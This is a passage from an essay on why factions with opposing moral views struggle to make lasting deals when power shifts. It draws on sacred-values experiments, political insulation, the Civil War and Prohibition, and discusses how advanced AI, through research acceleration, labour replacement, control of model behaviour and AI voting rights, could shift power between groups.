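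The payment reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as economists would expect. Among absolutists it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition to the deal. Settlers and refugees reacted the same way to their own versions. In some of these, the added benefit was a life free from the threat of violence, so the objection wasn't only to money.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect, although it gave the absolutists nothing material. It roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust. Among absolutist settlers, it cut intense support for a violent response to about a quarter of its level under the basic deal. But it didn't make people more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully and successfully. An apology or a renunciation may therefore make a declining faction willing to sign an agreement without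 giving it any more reason to believe the other side's promise.

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, found a similar reaction over a much newer cause. They surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, most of them young, male and university-educated. One experiment described a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some participants read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face more sanctions if it refused. Among the 14% who regarded nuclear energy as a sacred value, adding either the payment or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Neither addition made a difference to the other participants. Suspicion that the deal was a trick didn't account for the result.

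This supports the earlier finding only in part. Three researchers worked on both studies, and the drop in approval among the Iranians was barely significant. The effect didn't appear when the deal concerned nuclear weapons, although a similar share of people called the weapons program sacred. Evidently, an offer of money doesn't always backfire with people who refuse every trade-off in a survey.

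The presentation of a deal can matter even when its terms stay the same. In *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, Assouline and Trager (2015) surveyed a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Approval of an identical settlement depended strongly on whether the researchers described it as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis or for the Palestinians. Endorsement by religious figures also affected approval. Both effects worked largely by changing how fair people thought the outcome was.

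All of these studies measured reactions to imagined deals, and leaders may be more flexible than the people they lead, but they need those people's support. In *Contested Ground*, Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018) found that many Jewish Israelis, including voters for centrist and moderate-right parties, value the West Bank for reasons unrelated to its material worth. They conclude that this considerably narrows what an Israeli leader can offer, whichever parties are in government. Leaders may therefore be unable to agree to deals that fall within the bargaining range in a formal model.

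### Would people make moral trades?

Pelc's surveys of more than 4,300 Americans are more encouraging. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they were about to give $100 to a political cause and that someone else was about to give $100 to the opposing one. Pelc asked whether they would agree to send both gifts to a charity they liked instead, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, 86% agreed, and 73% agreed when they were the two sides of the abortion debate.

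In a second survey, Pelc tried to make the trade less attractive. It went to 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and the money would go to public parks, which few people feel strongly about. Even so, 83% agreed to the trade. Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78% versus 88%), but whether the other person was a moderate or a committed opponent made almost no difference.

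The first survey also asked people to choose their main reason for hesitating.

| Main concern | Party donations (1,122 people) | Abortion donations (1,122 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 160 | 189 |
| My side's organizations are more effective | 136 | 155 |
| The deal would betray my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
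| None of these | 477 | 382 |

Distrust was the most common specific concern on both issues, even for a simple exchange of $100. Pelc concludes that practical worries outweigh moral ones. That is clear for party donations, but on abortion 329 people raised one of the two moral objections, more than cited distrust. People seemed to object more to the deal itself when the moral issue was more serious.

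The way such trades are presented may also make people less willing to accept them. Pelc expected survey respondents to be more willing if they first read that members of Congress trade votes, but they became less willing, especially those who tended to judge actions by duty rather than results. Pelc also tested whether agreeing to a trade made people more tolerant of the other party, and in this draft the effect was not statistically significant. The summary of another version, Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that moral trade may increase political tolerance.

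Pelc's results probably differ from those of the experiments on sacred values in large part because the deals took a different form. Pelc's donors both gave up the same thing, and the money went to a cause they both liked. No one had to give up a principle for money or permit something they considered a grave wrong. The Palestinians and Israelis reacted best when the other side also gave up something sacred, which is closer to Pelc's exchange than a payment is. A rising faction may therefore do better to make a sacrifice of its own than to offer its rival money.

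But survey respondents don't have to give anything up, and Pelc's trade ends as soon as both gifts arrive. A real test almost took place in 2012, when a law professor designed a website called RePledge to match opposing donors. The Federal Election Commission approved it, but it never opened because it lacked funds. Even if it had succeeded, we would have learned little about agreements that have to survive twenty years of shifting power.

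### Promises kept for moral reasons

Moral stakes mostly make a deal harder, but they could also make it more secure if the rising faction has moral reasons to keep it. The philosopher John Rawls described two ways people with opposing views can live in peace, most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A modus vivendi is a truce that each side keeps because it wouldn't gain from breaking it. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the same political principles for reasons drawn from its own moral view.

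Rawls's example of a modus vivendi is religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other while neither could win, and either would have stopped once it was strong enough. Under an overlapping consensus, a group would keep supporting toleration even if it came to dominate society. Rawls's test is whether the arrangement would survive a change in the distribution of power, which is also what a declining faction needs to know.

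A doesn't need to be certain that B is sincere. In the example where A's chance of winning falls from 60% to 20%, A can expect 48 from a fight today. A 60–40 agreement gives A 60 if B has moral reasons to keep the terms, but perhaps only 16 if B is pretending. When most of the value lies after the shift, A should accept the agreement if it is at least 73% sure that B is sincere. That is a lot of confidence to place in a rival, especially one whose leaders may want different things once they have power.

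A weak group's present agreement is poor evidence of its sincerity, because the group often has practical reasons to sound agreeable. Forethought observes that people who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate with others. It also argues that people have reflected so little on morality that views which look close today could end up far apart, just as two people who walk in slightly different directions are near each other at first but far apart after many miles.

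People who accept a truce for practical reasons sometimes come to believe in it. Under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced in 1890 that God had told him to end polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, and Forethought uses the episode to show how pressure to conform can change what people believe. Rawls hoped that toleration would develop in a similar way, as people who had first accepted it reluctantly came to value it. But this takes generations, and a faction that expects to lose power within a few years can't wait that long for its rival's views to change.

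A declining faction would have the most reason to trust a rival whose moral view had included respect for opponents from the start, that had acted on that respect when it could have done otherwise, and whose successors would inherit the commitment. Even then, sincerity can undermine the deal. A faction that truly believes it is preventing a grave wrong may feel obliged to break a bargain that permits one, particularly if it agreed to the terms when it was weak and thinks them unfair. It might do so even when this badly harms its own interests, which a cynical rival would not do.

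The size of the stakes makes this worse for linear views. In the example, B could eventually demand 84, but A would rather fight today than accept less than 48, which leaves B at most 52. Keeping the promise therefore has to be worth at least 32 to B's conscience, nearly a third of everything in dispute. Someone who thinks broken promises are wrong may well give up a third of an inheritance to keep one. It is less clear whether they would give up a third of all future happiness, if that is how they see the stakes, and doing so might be wrong by their own moral view.

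Rawls expected an overlapping consensus only among people who already accept that others may reasonably live by different views. Factions that accept this object less to each other having control, so a wider range of deals could satisfy both. Factions that see each other's aims as gravely wrong have the narrowest range, and they are also the least likely to have moral reasons to leave each other alone.

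## How could advanced AI shift power between groups with different values?

A deal is hardest to keep when a shift in power is large, fast, foreseeable and hard to reverse. Advanced AI could produce such shifts in at least five ways.

| What changes | Who would rise | Who would decline |
|---|---|---|
| One state or company pulls ahead in AI | The leader, and groups whose values it shares | Its rivals, and groups at home with no say over it |
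| AI replaces human labor | People who own or control AI systems | People who live by their work |
| Widely used models carry particular values | Whoever decides how the models behave | Groups whose views the models discourage |
| AI systems gain moral standing or votes | The systems, and people who share their aims | People who deny that AI systems have moral claims |
| AI-assisted reflection changes minds | Views that win converts | Views that lose them |

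### One side pulls ahead in AI

A lead in AI could grow on its own if the leader's systems do the research that produces better systems. By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, by September. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

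OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better models. The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. People at OpenAI still decide which research to pursue.

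METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

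If every lab sped up equally, none would gain on the others. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, but it may only show how sensitive the estimate is to the choice of models.

Rivals can see that AI research is speeding up, but they can't easily tell how far ahead the leader will get. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help other developers. Uncertainty about the leader's progress could discourage a preventive fight or, as with Iraq, provoke one. Publishing more would not remove the problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public figures on how much AI research AI itself performs and how companies allocate their computing power,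 but if those figures rose quickly, rivals would learn how little time they had left.

The best reason to doubt that one side will pull far ahead is that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are not far behind the leading models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that, as of December 3, 2026, a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the best open model's score 93 days earlier. Several major open releases since 2024 were about two to six months behind when they came out. Labs may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer. The gap also varies by skill, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer one in cybersecurity, the skill that bears most directly on sabotage and defense.

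Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates that they are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's figures give less reason to expect this. A leading open model of 2024 was 71 days behind when it was released, and the best open model of November 2026 was 64 days behind.

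The gap in ability can also grow while the delay between closed and open models stays the same. At the rates Mozilla reports, a lead of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the leading labs doubled their pace and open models stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would be about 3. A group that downloads a model also needs computing power to run it, so groups with equally capable models can still differ in power. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

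A three-month lead is therefore easy to reverse unless the leader can do something decisive with it in that time. That could change if AI took over most AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks naively extrapolating METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. If a short lead became decisive, a rival state might consider using force, while a weaker party or movement at home would have fewer options.

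### People lose the power to withhold their labor

Employers and governments have to take account of people whose work they need. If AI systems did that work better and more cheaply, a strike would no longer cost an employer much. If they could also replace soldiers, police and officials, a government could ignore an election with the cooperation of far fewer people.

The people who control AI could promise everyone else a permanent share of the wealth. But once they no longer needed anyone else's labor, they would have less reason to pay, and the public would have fewer ways to make them. The public would then be the declining side in Fearon's argument.

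Workers hold every kind of moral view, so their loss of power would shift influence between views only if the people who control AI want something different. Forethought suggests that liberal and egalitarian values may have spread partly because societies that held them did better economically, an advantage that could disappear once human labor has no economic value. Forethought also notes that mistreated groups have often won better treatment by organizing and striking. If nobody needs their labor, such groups can still protest and persuade, but striking would no longer give them leverage.

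A survey of 101 OpenAI staff suggests how replaceable skilled workers could become. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents, The Rundown AI reported. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas. But the choice was hypothetical and OpenAI builds such agents, so the survey provides little evidence about nurses or electricians.

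The wider public is uneasy about AI, but polls don't show how many people expect to lose power because of it. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People could hold these views without having thought about how AI might affect their bargaining position.

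Voters still have the power to hinder AI companies. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, and CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. The news site Capital B reported that opponents mostly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence that people were trying to prevent their own loss of power. That loss may be the easiest of the five shifts to foresee, but its speed depends on how quickly AI spreads beyond software and research. It would be very hard to reverse if elections stopped mattering.

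### Companies and governments decide how models behave

A model that advises millions of people, or runs part of an army or a tax office, gives influence to whoever sets its rules. Some writers on ethics treat this as a way to shape the long-term future. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants developers to commit their models to following the true moral theory, if there is one, or else a reasonable compromise between theories. People who think their religion already contains the truth, or who don't want machines to revise their values, might see that commitment as a victory for their opponents.

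The most serious public conflict so far over who sets the rules is between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and it is more about how people may use a model than about the moral views the model expresses. The Pentagon said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their tools. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human making the decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the company already supported 98 to 99% of potential applications, according to PPC Land.

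In a statement on February 26, 2026, Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that today's technology can't do some things safely and reliably. Ford reported in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (2026) that military officials had threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force the company to comply.

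The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets it exclude Claude from its supply chain. An appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The panel split 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

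The government and Anthropic each have reason to distrust what the other could do later. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier can promise not to interfere with a model that an army depends on, but the supplier's power grows as the army becomes more dependent. Anthropic would have to trust future officials to use its systems with restraint, and a promise of "lawful use" doesn't help much if those officials can change the law or interpret it generously.

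The dispute has some features of a commitment problem, but the theory doesn't explain all of it. The two sides also disagreed about the uses themselves, which Anthropic considered wrong or unsafe whatever happened to the balance of power later. Amodei wrote that the company could not agree "in good conscience," which suggests that a larger contract would not have settled the dispute, even though it concerned only 1 or 2% of applications.

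Power over a model's behavior can shift quickly, because a developer can change the model's rules with the next version. The shift may be easy to reverse for the same reason. It becomes harder to reverse if other institutions come to depend on the model, if the model helps train its successors, or if people adopt its views. Open-weight models weaken this kind of control, since anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain them. But they depend on governments allowing them. Mozilla notes that policymakers in Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

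### AI systems gain moral claims or votes

If people came to see AI systems as beings with their own interests, their numbers could become a source of power. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving AI systems economic and political rights. They could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, much as each new generation gradually takes over from its parents. He thinks this would be good if the systems were wise and well tested.

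Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives the vote to a million AI systems, and their number doubles every year. The AI systems would cast 24% of the votes after five years and 72% after eight. No human population has ever grown that fast. Once the AI systems were a majority, taking the vote away from them would be very difficult.

AI systems could shift power between moral factions even before they can bargain for themselves. If they could vote, they might vote for the values their developers gave them, so whoever trained the most popular model could gain millions of votes by copying it. There would be little room for compromise, because people who think AI systems have no moral claims would see this as election fraud, while people who think they do would see any limit on the systems' numbers or rights as a grave injustice.

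We don't know how to count AI systems, because many copies of one model can run at once and a copy may last only minutes. OpenAI measures their working time instead. It reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, though until June they had worked less in total than the humans. This shows how quickly AI work can grow, but none of these agents can vote, and their number currently gives them no political power.

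Opponents of AI rights could see the danger well in advance, because extending the vote requires a public decision, and a majority that expects to lose power can refuse. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who favors a gradual transfer, expects specific decisions along the way, such as whether to give AI systems control over the legal system. A series of smaller concessions would be harder to judge. A right not to be deleted at will, or a right to own property, might seem harmless but, like the Finnish islands, could make the next demand harder to refuse.

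### Reflection changes people's minds

A faction can decline because people change their moral views, even if nobody takes anything from it. AI could help people examine those views far more thoroughly than they can today. If the supporters of one view expect this to win them converts, their opponents have reason to settle the important questions before that happens, or to limit how freely people can reflect.

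It isn't clear which views would gain. Forethought doubts that reflection would lead everyone to the same views, even with superintelligent advisers. People start from different intuitions and disagree about which arguments should count. Many would also choose advisers who share their basic beliefs, as politicians do. Others might understand what further reflection would lead them to believe and reject it, because their more reflective self seems alien to them. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that AI systems will find moral truths but expects that many people won't believe the systems or won't care.

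Someone who predicts that careful, honest thought would defeat their own view has a reason to doubt it now. If they accept that reason, they have no cause to resist. Only people who distrust the process, or who want to keep their present values whatever the arguments, would behave like a declining faction. Many people could distrust the process. If a company with known moral commitments trained the advisers, its opponents might reasonably suspect it of steering people, and they would then have the same complaint as in a dispute over the models' values.

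A group can also gain power without persuading anyone to share its values. People who care as much about the distant future as about the present have reason to save more, which increases their share of wealth. Forethought thinks altruists may benefit in this way, but patient people with selfish or mistaken aims may benefit too. Suppose a patient group owns 10% of all wealth and reinvests all its returns, while everyone else reinvests half. At a return of 5% a year, the group would own half of all wealth after about 91 years. If AI raised returns to 30%, this would take about 18 years.

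Such growth is gradual and fairly easy to predict, and it involves no single decision that an opponent could deter. But it may come too late to matter if people make the most important decisions soon after advanced AI arrives, before patient savers have accumulated much. Their opponents will have good reason to push for early decisions.

### Moral groups overlap and seldom act as one

The commitment problem requires actors that can foresee a loss, decide how to respond and carry out that decision. A state or a company can do this fairly well, but people who share only a moral view can't do it as a group. For example, nobody can sign a treaty for everyone who cares about animals, and many of those people disagree about what it should say.

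People also belong to several groups at once, and their allies change with the issue. In its statement refusing the Pentagon's demand, Anthropic also cited its support for strict export controls on chips, which it wants in order to give democracies an advantage. It opposed the American government on surveillance and autonomous weapons but wanted American power to grow relative to China's. The government wasn't united either. The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, but a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too fast, so the divide over AI doesn't simply follow the one between left and right.

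All this makes preventive action less likely. A voter who expects to lose on AI rights may expect to gain on animal welfare, and may have friends and colleagues who disagree with them on both. Those who do want to act face the usual free-rider problem, since each person's effort benefits everyone who shares their view, including those who do nothing. Moral conviction reduces this problem, because committed people count the good done for others as a reason to act, but rarely eliminates it.

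The same lack of unity makes an agreement harder to reach and to trust. If a movement has no leader who can bind its members, its opponents can't rely on its promises, even if most members mean to keep them. A splinter group may reject the deal, or the next generation may reopen it. A conflict can also begin without a whole faction acting, because a company's board, a government agency or a narrow majority in a legislature can take a step that commits millions of people who never agreed to it.

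AI may also make factions more unified. Today, a movement has to persuade thousands of volunteers and officials to work toward the same goal, and many will quarrel or leave. A group with enough computing power could instead give the work to copies of one model trained on its values. If the copies reliably followed instructions, even a small sect could pursue its goals with little internal conflict or desertion.

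## What have moral factions done when they expected to lose power?

A faction that expects to lose power in a democracy rarely starts a war, and more often uses its remaining time in office to make its policies hard to undo, even if that makes them work less well. Political scientists call this form of lock-in policy insulation. Researchers can check when factions resort to it because it leaves a record of laws and votes.

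### Making a policy hard to change

American government agencies often have to follow elaborate procedures that slow them down. The political scientist Terry Moe argued around 1990 that the groups behind an agency often want this, and that they restrict the agency with detailed rules because they know their opponents may one day control it. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, modeled this argument and found that it holds only for some groups.

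In the model, two groups, A and B, compete for office. In each period, A wins with probability γ, and otherwise B wins. The winner runs its own program and can cancel the other group's. A program is worth 1 per period to its supporters if it runs alone, and β if both programs run. The first time a group holds office, it can also insulate its program, which permanently prevents opponents from canceling it but reduces its value to a fraction α of what it was.

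Suppose A is in office now, B doesn't insulate, and each group cancels the other's program whenever it can. Without insulation, A gets 1 now and an average of γ in each later period. With insulation, it gets α when it is in office and αβ when it isn't. With the discount factor δ as before, insulation is worthwhile if

α > (1 − δ + δγ) / (1 − δ + δ[γ + (1 − γ)β]).

The table applies this condition with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration.

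| A's chance of holding office in each later period | Largest share of its program's value that A would give up to insulate it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 5% |

A group that expects to be out of office most of the time would accept a badly damaged program if it were safe, while a group that usually wins would accept almost no damage. Moe's examples of the first kind were environmentalists and consumer groups, who had little power before they won new agencies. By contrast, the broadcasters who wanted radio regulation in 1927 had no organized opponents, and Congress gave the new radio commission wide discretion. Powell traces insulation to the same cause as preventive war, a large and rapid shift in power. A group in office today with a 10% chance of being there next term faces such a shift.

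The two groups could also agree to leave each other's programs alone. If any breach ended the agreement forever, a group would keep to it only if β were at least 1 − δ + δp, where p is the group's chance of holding office. With δ at 0.95, a group with even odds of holding office needs a β of 0.525, but one that expects to win 90% of the time needs 0.905. Tolerance is therefore easier to sustain when both sides expect to take turns in power than when one expects to dominate.

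*Protection as a Commitment Problem* (Davis, 2019) explains why an industry facing foreign competition might prefer tariffs to compensation, even though tariffs cost the country more. A government could pay the industry to accept free trade, and both would gain. But free trade would shrink the industry and scatter its workers into other jobs, and it would soon be too weak to make the government keep paying. Tariffs preserve the industry's political influence. A moral faction might likewise refuse a generous payment if accepting it meant losing the members and institutions that give it influence.

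Some of the best evidence for insulation comes from the item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a budget. Forty-three of the fifty states have one, and in most cases the legislature proposed it, although it reduces the legislature's power. In *Endogenous Budget Institutions and Political Insulation* (2001), de Figueiredo used data from 1865 to 1994 to show that fiscal conservatives were the most likely to propose an item veto, but only when a weak electoral record gave them reason to expect defeat. Budget crises made no difference. The conservatives gave up some control over spending while they had a majority to restrain the liberal majorities that would come later.

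The most important American example may be the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still governs how federal agencies make rules. In 1940 President Roosevelt vetoed an earlier bill to restrain the agencies, but Democrats supported the 1946 act. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) argues that they changed their position because, after Roosevelt's death in 1945, they expected a Republican president to take over the agencies that ran their New Deal programs. The paper adds that Democrats trusted the courts to protect those programs after thirteen years of Democratic appointments. Democrats ended up winning the next presidential election.

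Acs and Ruder (2011), in *Administrative Procedure Acts as a Mechanism of Political Control*, doubt this explanation because the acts cover nearly all agencies, while rules designed to protect one program would apply to only one agency. They argue that legislatures want the acts either to keep agencies following their instructions under divided government or to help a friendly governor manage agencies, and they find support for this in the states. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh (2004), in *The Political Economy of State-Level Administrative Procedure Acts*, found evidence for both views. States were more likely to pass an act when a large Democratic majority faced a Republican governor, and also when Democratic control seemed temporary. The pattern was specific to Democrats, just as the item veto appealed to conservatives. This suggests that a faction expecting to lose power also needs a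 tool that suits its aims before it will try to constrain its successors.

These studies mostly infer politicians' expectations from election results. *Strategic Delegation*, an experiment with state legislators and their staff, tested the effect of expectations directly. When elections were uncertain, participants became more likely to give a program to an independent agency or divide it among several. This supports Moe's claim about uncertainty more than de Figueiredo's about weakness, although the participants' choices had no real consequences for them.

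An agency's insulation from political control can last for decades without being permanent. From 1914, federal law allowed a president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for misconduct or poor performance, and the Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1935. In 2026, after independent agencies had relied on that ruling for 91 years, the Court overturned it by six votes to three, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported.

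### Handing power to the courts

Since about 1980, many countries have adopted bills of rights and let judges strike down laws that violate them. Hirschl (2004) argues in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* that this is often a defensive move by established elites losing influence in parliament, though people usually see it as a victory for human rights. In his account, these elites transfer decisions to judges who share their values. Business leaders who want protection from the state help them, as do judges who want more power. Hirschl expects elites to do this when courts have a reputation for impartiality, the elites largely control judicial appointments, and past rulings suggest that judges will side with them.

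Tom Ginsburg's insurance theory is similar, but it assumes that parties don't know who will win, so they create strong courts to protect whichever of them loses. The theory fits several transitions to democracy. In Taiwan, one party controlled the process and the constitutional court remained weak, while in South Korea three parties of roughly equal strength created a stronger court in 1988. Spain and Portugal quickly gave judges the power to review laws, but Greece, where one party held more than 70% of the seats, did not.

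Hirschl thinks insurance can't explain Israel's 1992 reform, because leading members of both the governing Likud party and its main rival, Labour, supported it. He sees them as part of a mostly secular elite that was protecting its values against groups with growing influence in parliament. The motive is less clear than this suggests. One of the two new laws passed by only 32 votes to 21 in a parliament of 120, and the Supreme Court itself decided three years later that the laws gave it the power to strike down statutes. The ruling fits Hirschl's view of ambitious judges, but it makes the outcome look less like a plan that politicians agreed on.

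The timing is more suggestive in Mexico, where the party that had governed for decades strengthened the Supreme Court in 1994 and lost the presidency in 2000. Even here, Hirschl says only that the reform may be seen as a calculated attempt to preserve the party's influence. He infers motives mostly from who benefited and when, and that evidence doesn't rule out that sincere believers in rights could have produced some of the same reforms.

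His earlier study, *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization*, also covers Canada, New Zealand and South Africa. New Zealand is a poor fit, because an elite seeking lock-in would be expected to let judges strike down statutes, and the country's 1990 Bill of Rights doesn't. South Africa fits much better, because its white government had long rejected a bill of rights but came to favor one as majority rule approached. The African National Congress, which was about to take power, wanted one too, so both the declining and the rising side accepted the lock-in created by the 1993 constitution.

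### The slave states before 1861

The slave states of the American South faced a decline in power that looked permanent, in a dispute that people on both sides regarded as moral. In December 1860, President-elect Abraham Lincoln wrote to the Georgia politician Alexander Stephens that the South had no reason to fear for slavery where it already existed. He said the real difference was that Southerners thought slavery was right and should expand, while his Republican Party thought it was wrong and should be restricted.

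The free states had more people and more seats in the House of Representatives, but each state has two senators whatever its population. From 1820 to 1850, Congress kept the number of free and slave states roughly equal by admitting new ones in pairs, beginning with Maine and Missouri. In his *American Civil War Project*, especially a 1998 chapter, Barry Weingast argued that this balance served as a commitment device. As long as the South held half the Senate, it could block any law against slavery and didn't have to trust Northern promises. In 1846 and 1847, for example, the House voted to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico, but the Senate never passed the ban.

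The balance between free and slave states ended in 1850, when California joined as a free state, and by 1860 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. John C. Calhoun, slavery's leading defender in the Senate, said in his last major speech, in March 1850, that the old equilibrium was gone. He called for a constitutional amendment to restore the South's power to protect itself, because he didn't think the South could rely on Northern goodwill.

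The South stayed in the Union for another ten years after losing the Senate, which suggests that the loss wasn't decisive. It also won some major victories in that time. Congress opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery in 1854, and in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't ban slavery from the territories. The Democratic Party provided some of the protection that the South had lost in the Senate, because it needed support in both the North and the South and its rules let Southerners block a presidential candidate they disliked. The party split in 1860, and Lincoln won without carrying any slave states.

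South Carolina's fear of losing power is well documented. When it seceded in December 1860, the state warned in its official declaration that once the Republicans took over the government, the slave states would no longer have the power to protect themselves.

Grodzins and Moss point out that Lincoln and other Republicans had repeatedly promised not to interfere with slavery in the states that already had it, and believed they had no constitutional right to interfere. The Corwin Amendment would have made this promise part of the Constitution by prohibiting any future amendment that let Congress abolish slavery within a state. Both houses passed it by the required two-thirds just before Lincoln took office. In his inaugural address, Lincoln said he had no objection to making the guarantee explicit and irrevocable. Only a few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant.

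By then, seven states had seceded, and the amendment offered them little they didn't already have. Three-quarters of the states must approve any change to the Constitution, so the fifteen slave states could have blocked abolition until there were sixty states. But if Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky and Missouri had given up slavery on their own, the free states could have outvoted the remaining eleven once the Union had 44 states, as it did in 1890.

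A Republican president could also weaken slavery without changing the Constitution. Governor Joseph Brown of Georgia warned in December 1860 that Lincoln would use federal jobs to build a party inside the South, where most white families owned no slaves. The Corwin Amendment would not have prevented this, and it did not apply to the western territories, where Lincoln refused to let slavery spread. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states, but secessionists feared a gradual loss of power that could happen without federal abolition.

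A writer on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva doubts that a commitment problem caused the Civil War. The core Confederate states were prepared to fight by the time they voted to secede, so nobody had to guess whether a promise of peace was sincere. The North only had to choose a strategy. This is a reasonable objection about why the North fought, but the South decided to leave first, and its expected loss of power helps explain that decision.

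Overconfidence is another possible cause of Southern secession. Slaves made up a large part of Southern wealth, all of which would be at risk if the South lost a war, and the American Economic Association notes that the decision to secede still puzzles historians and economists. Charles Calomiris and Jonathan Pritchett studied slave sales in New Orleans and found that prices fell by about a third from their 1860 peak as Southerners became more pessimistic about how a war might end. Many secessionists may have expected the North to let them go or to give up quickly. If so, they seceded partly because they underestimated how much they could lose in a conflict, and a shift in power alone would not have led them to secede.

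The moral disagreement also made a settlement harder. Many Northerners could tolerate slavery where it existed only because they expected it to die out, and secessionists wanted to prevent that. A deal that secured slavery forever would have removed these Northerners' reason for tolerating slavery at all.

Southern states seceded to protect slavery, but secession led to a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers and to the abolition of slavery by the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865. The four million enslaved people had no part in the earlier bargaining, and a successful compromise between the two factions would have kept them enslaved for longer.

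### Prohibition and the 1920 census

Opponents of alcohol tried to lock in a ban while they were still winning. The Anti-Saloon League, a lobbying group with strong support in Protestant churches, began a campaign for a constitutional ban in 1913. The House voted for one by 197 to 190 the next year, well short of the two-thirds required. The 1916 elections brought in more "dry" members, who supported a ban, and Congress passed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917. The states ratified it in just over a year, and national Prohibition began in January 1920.

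The drys, who supported Prohibition, already had much of what they wanted. About half the states had banned the sale of alcohol by 1917, and a federal law of 1913 helped them keep out shipments from "wet" states, where alcohol was legal. But a later Congress could repeal that law, while just thirteen of the 48 states could block the repeal of an amendment. The Anti-Saloon League also wanted to close the saloons in wet states, so leaving each side in control of its own states didn't satisfy it.

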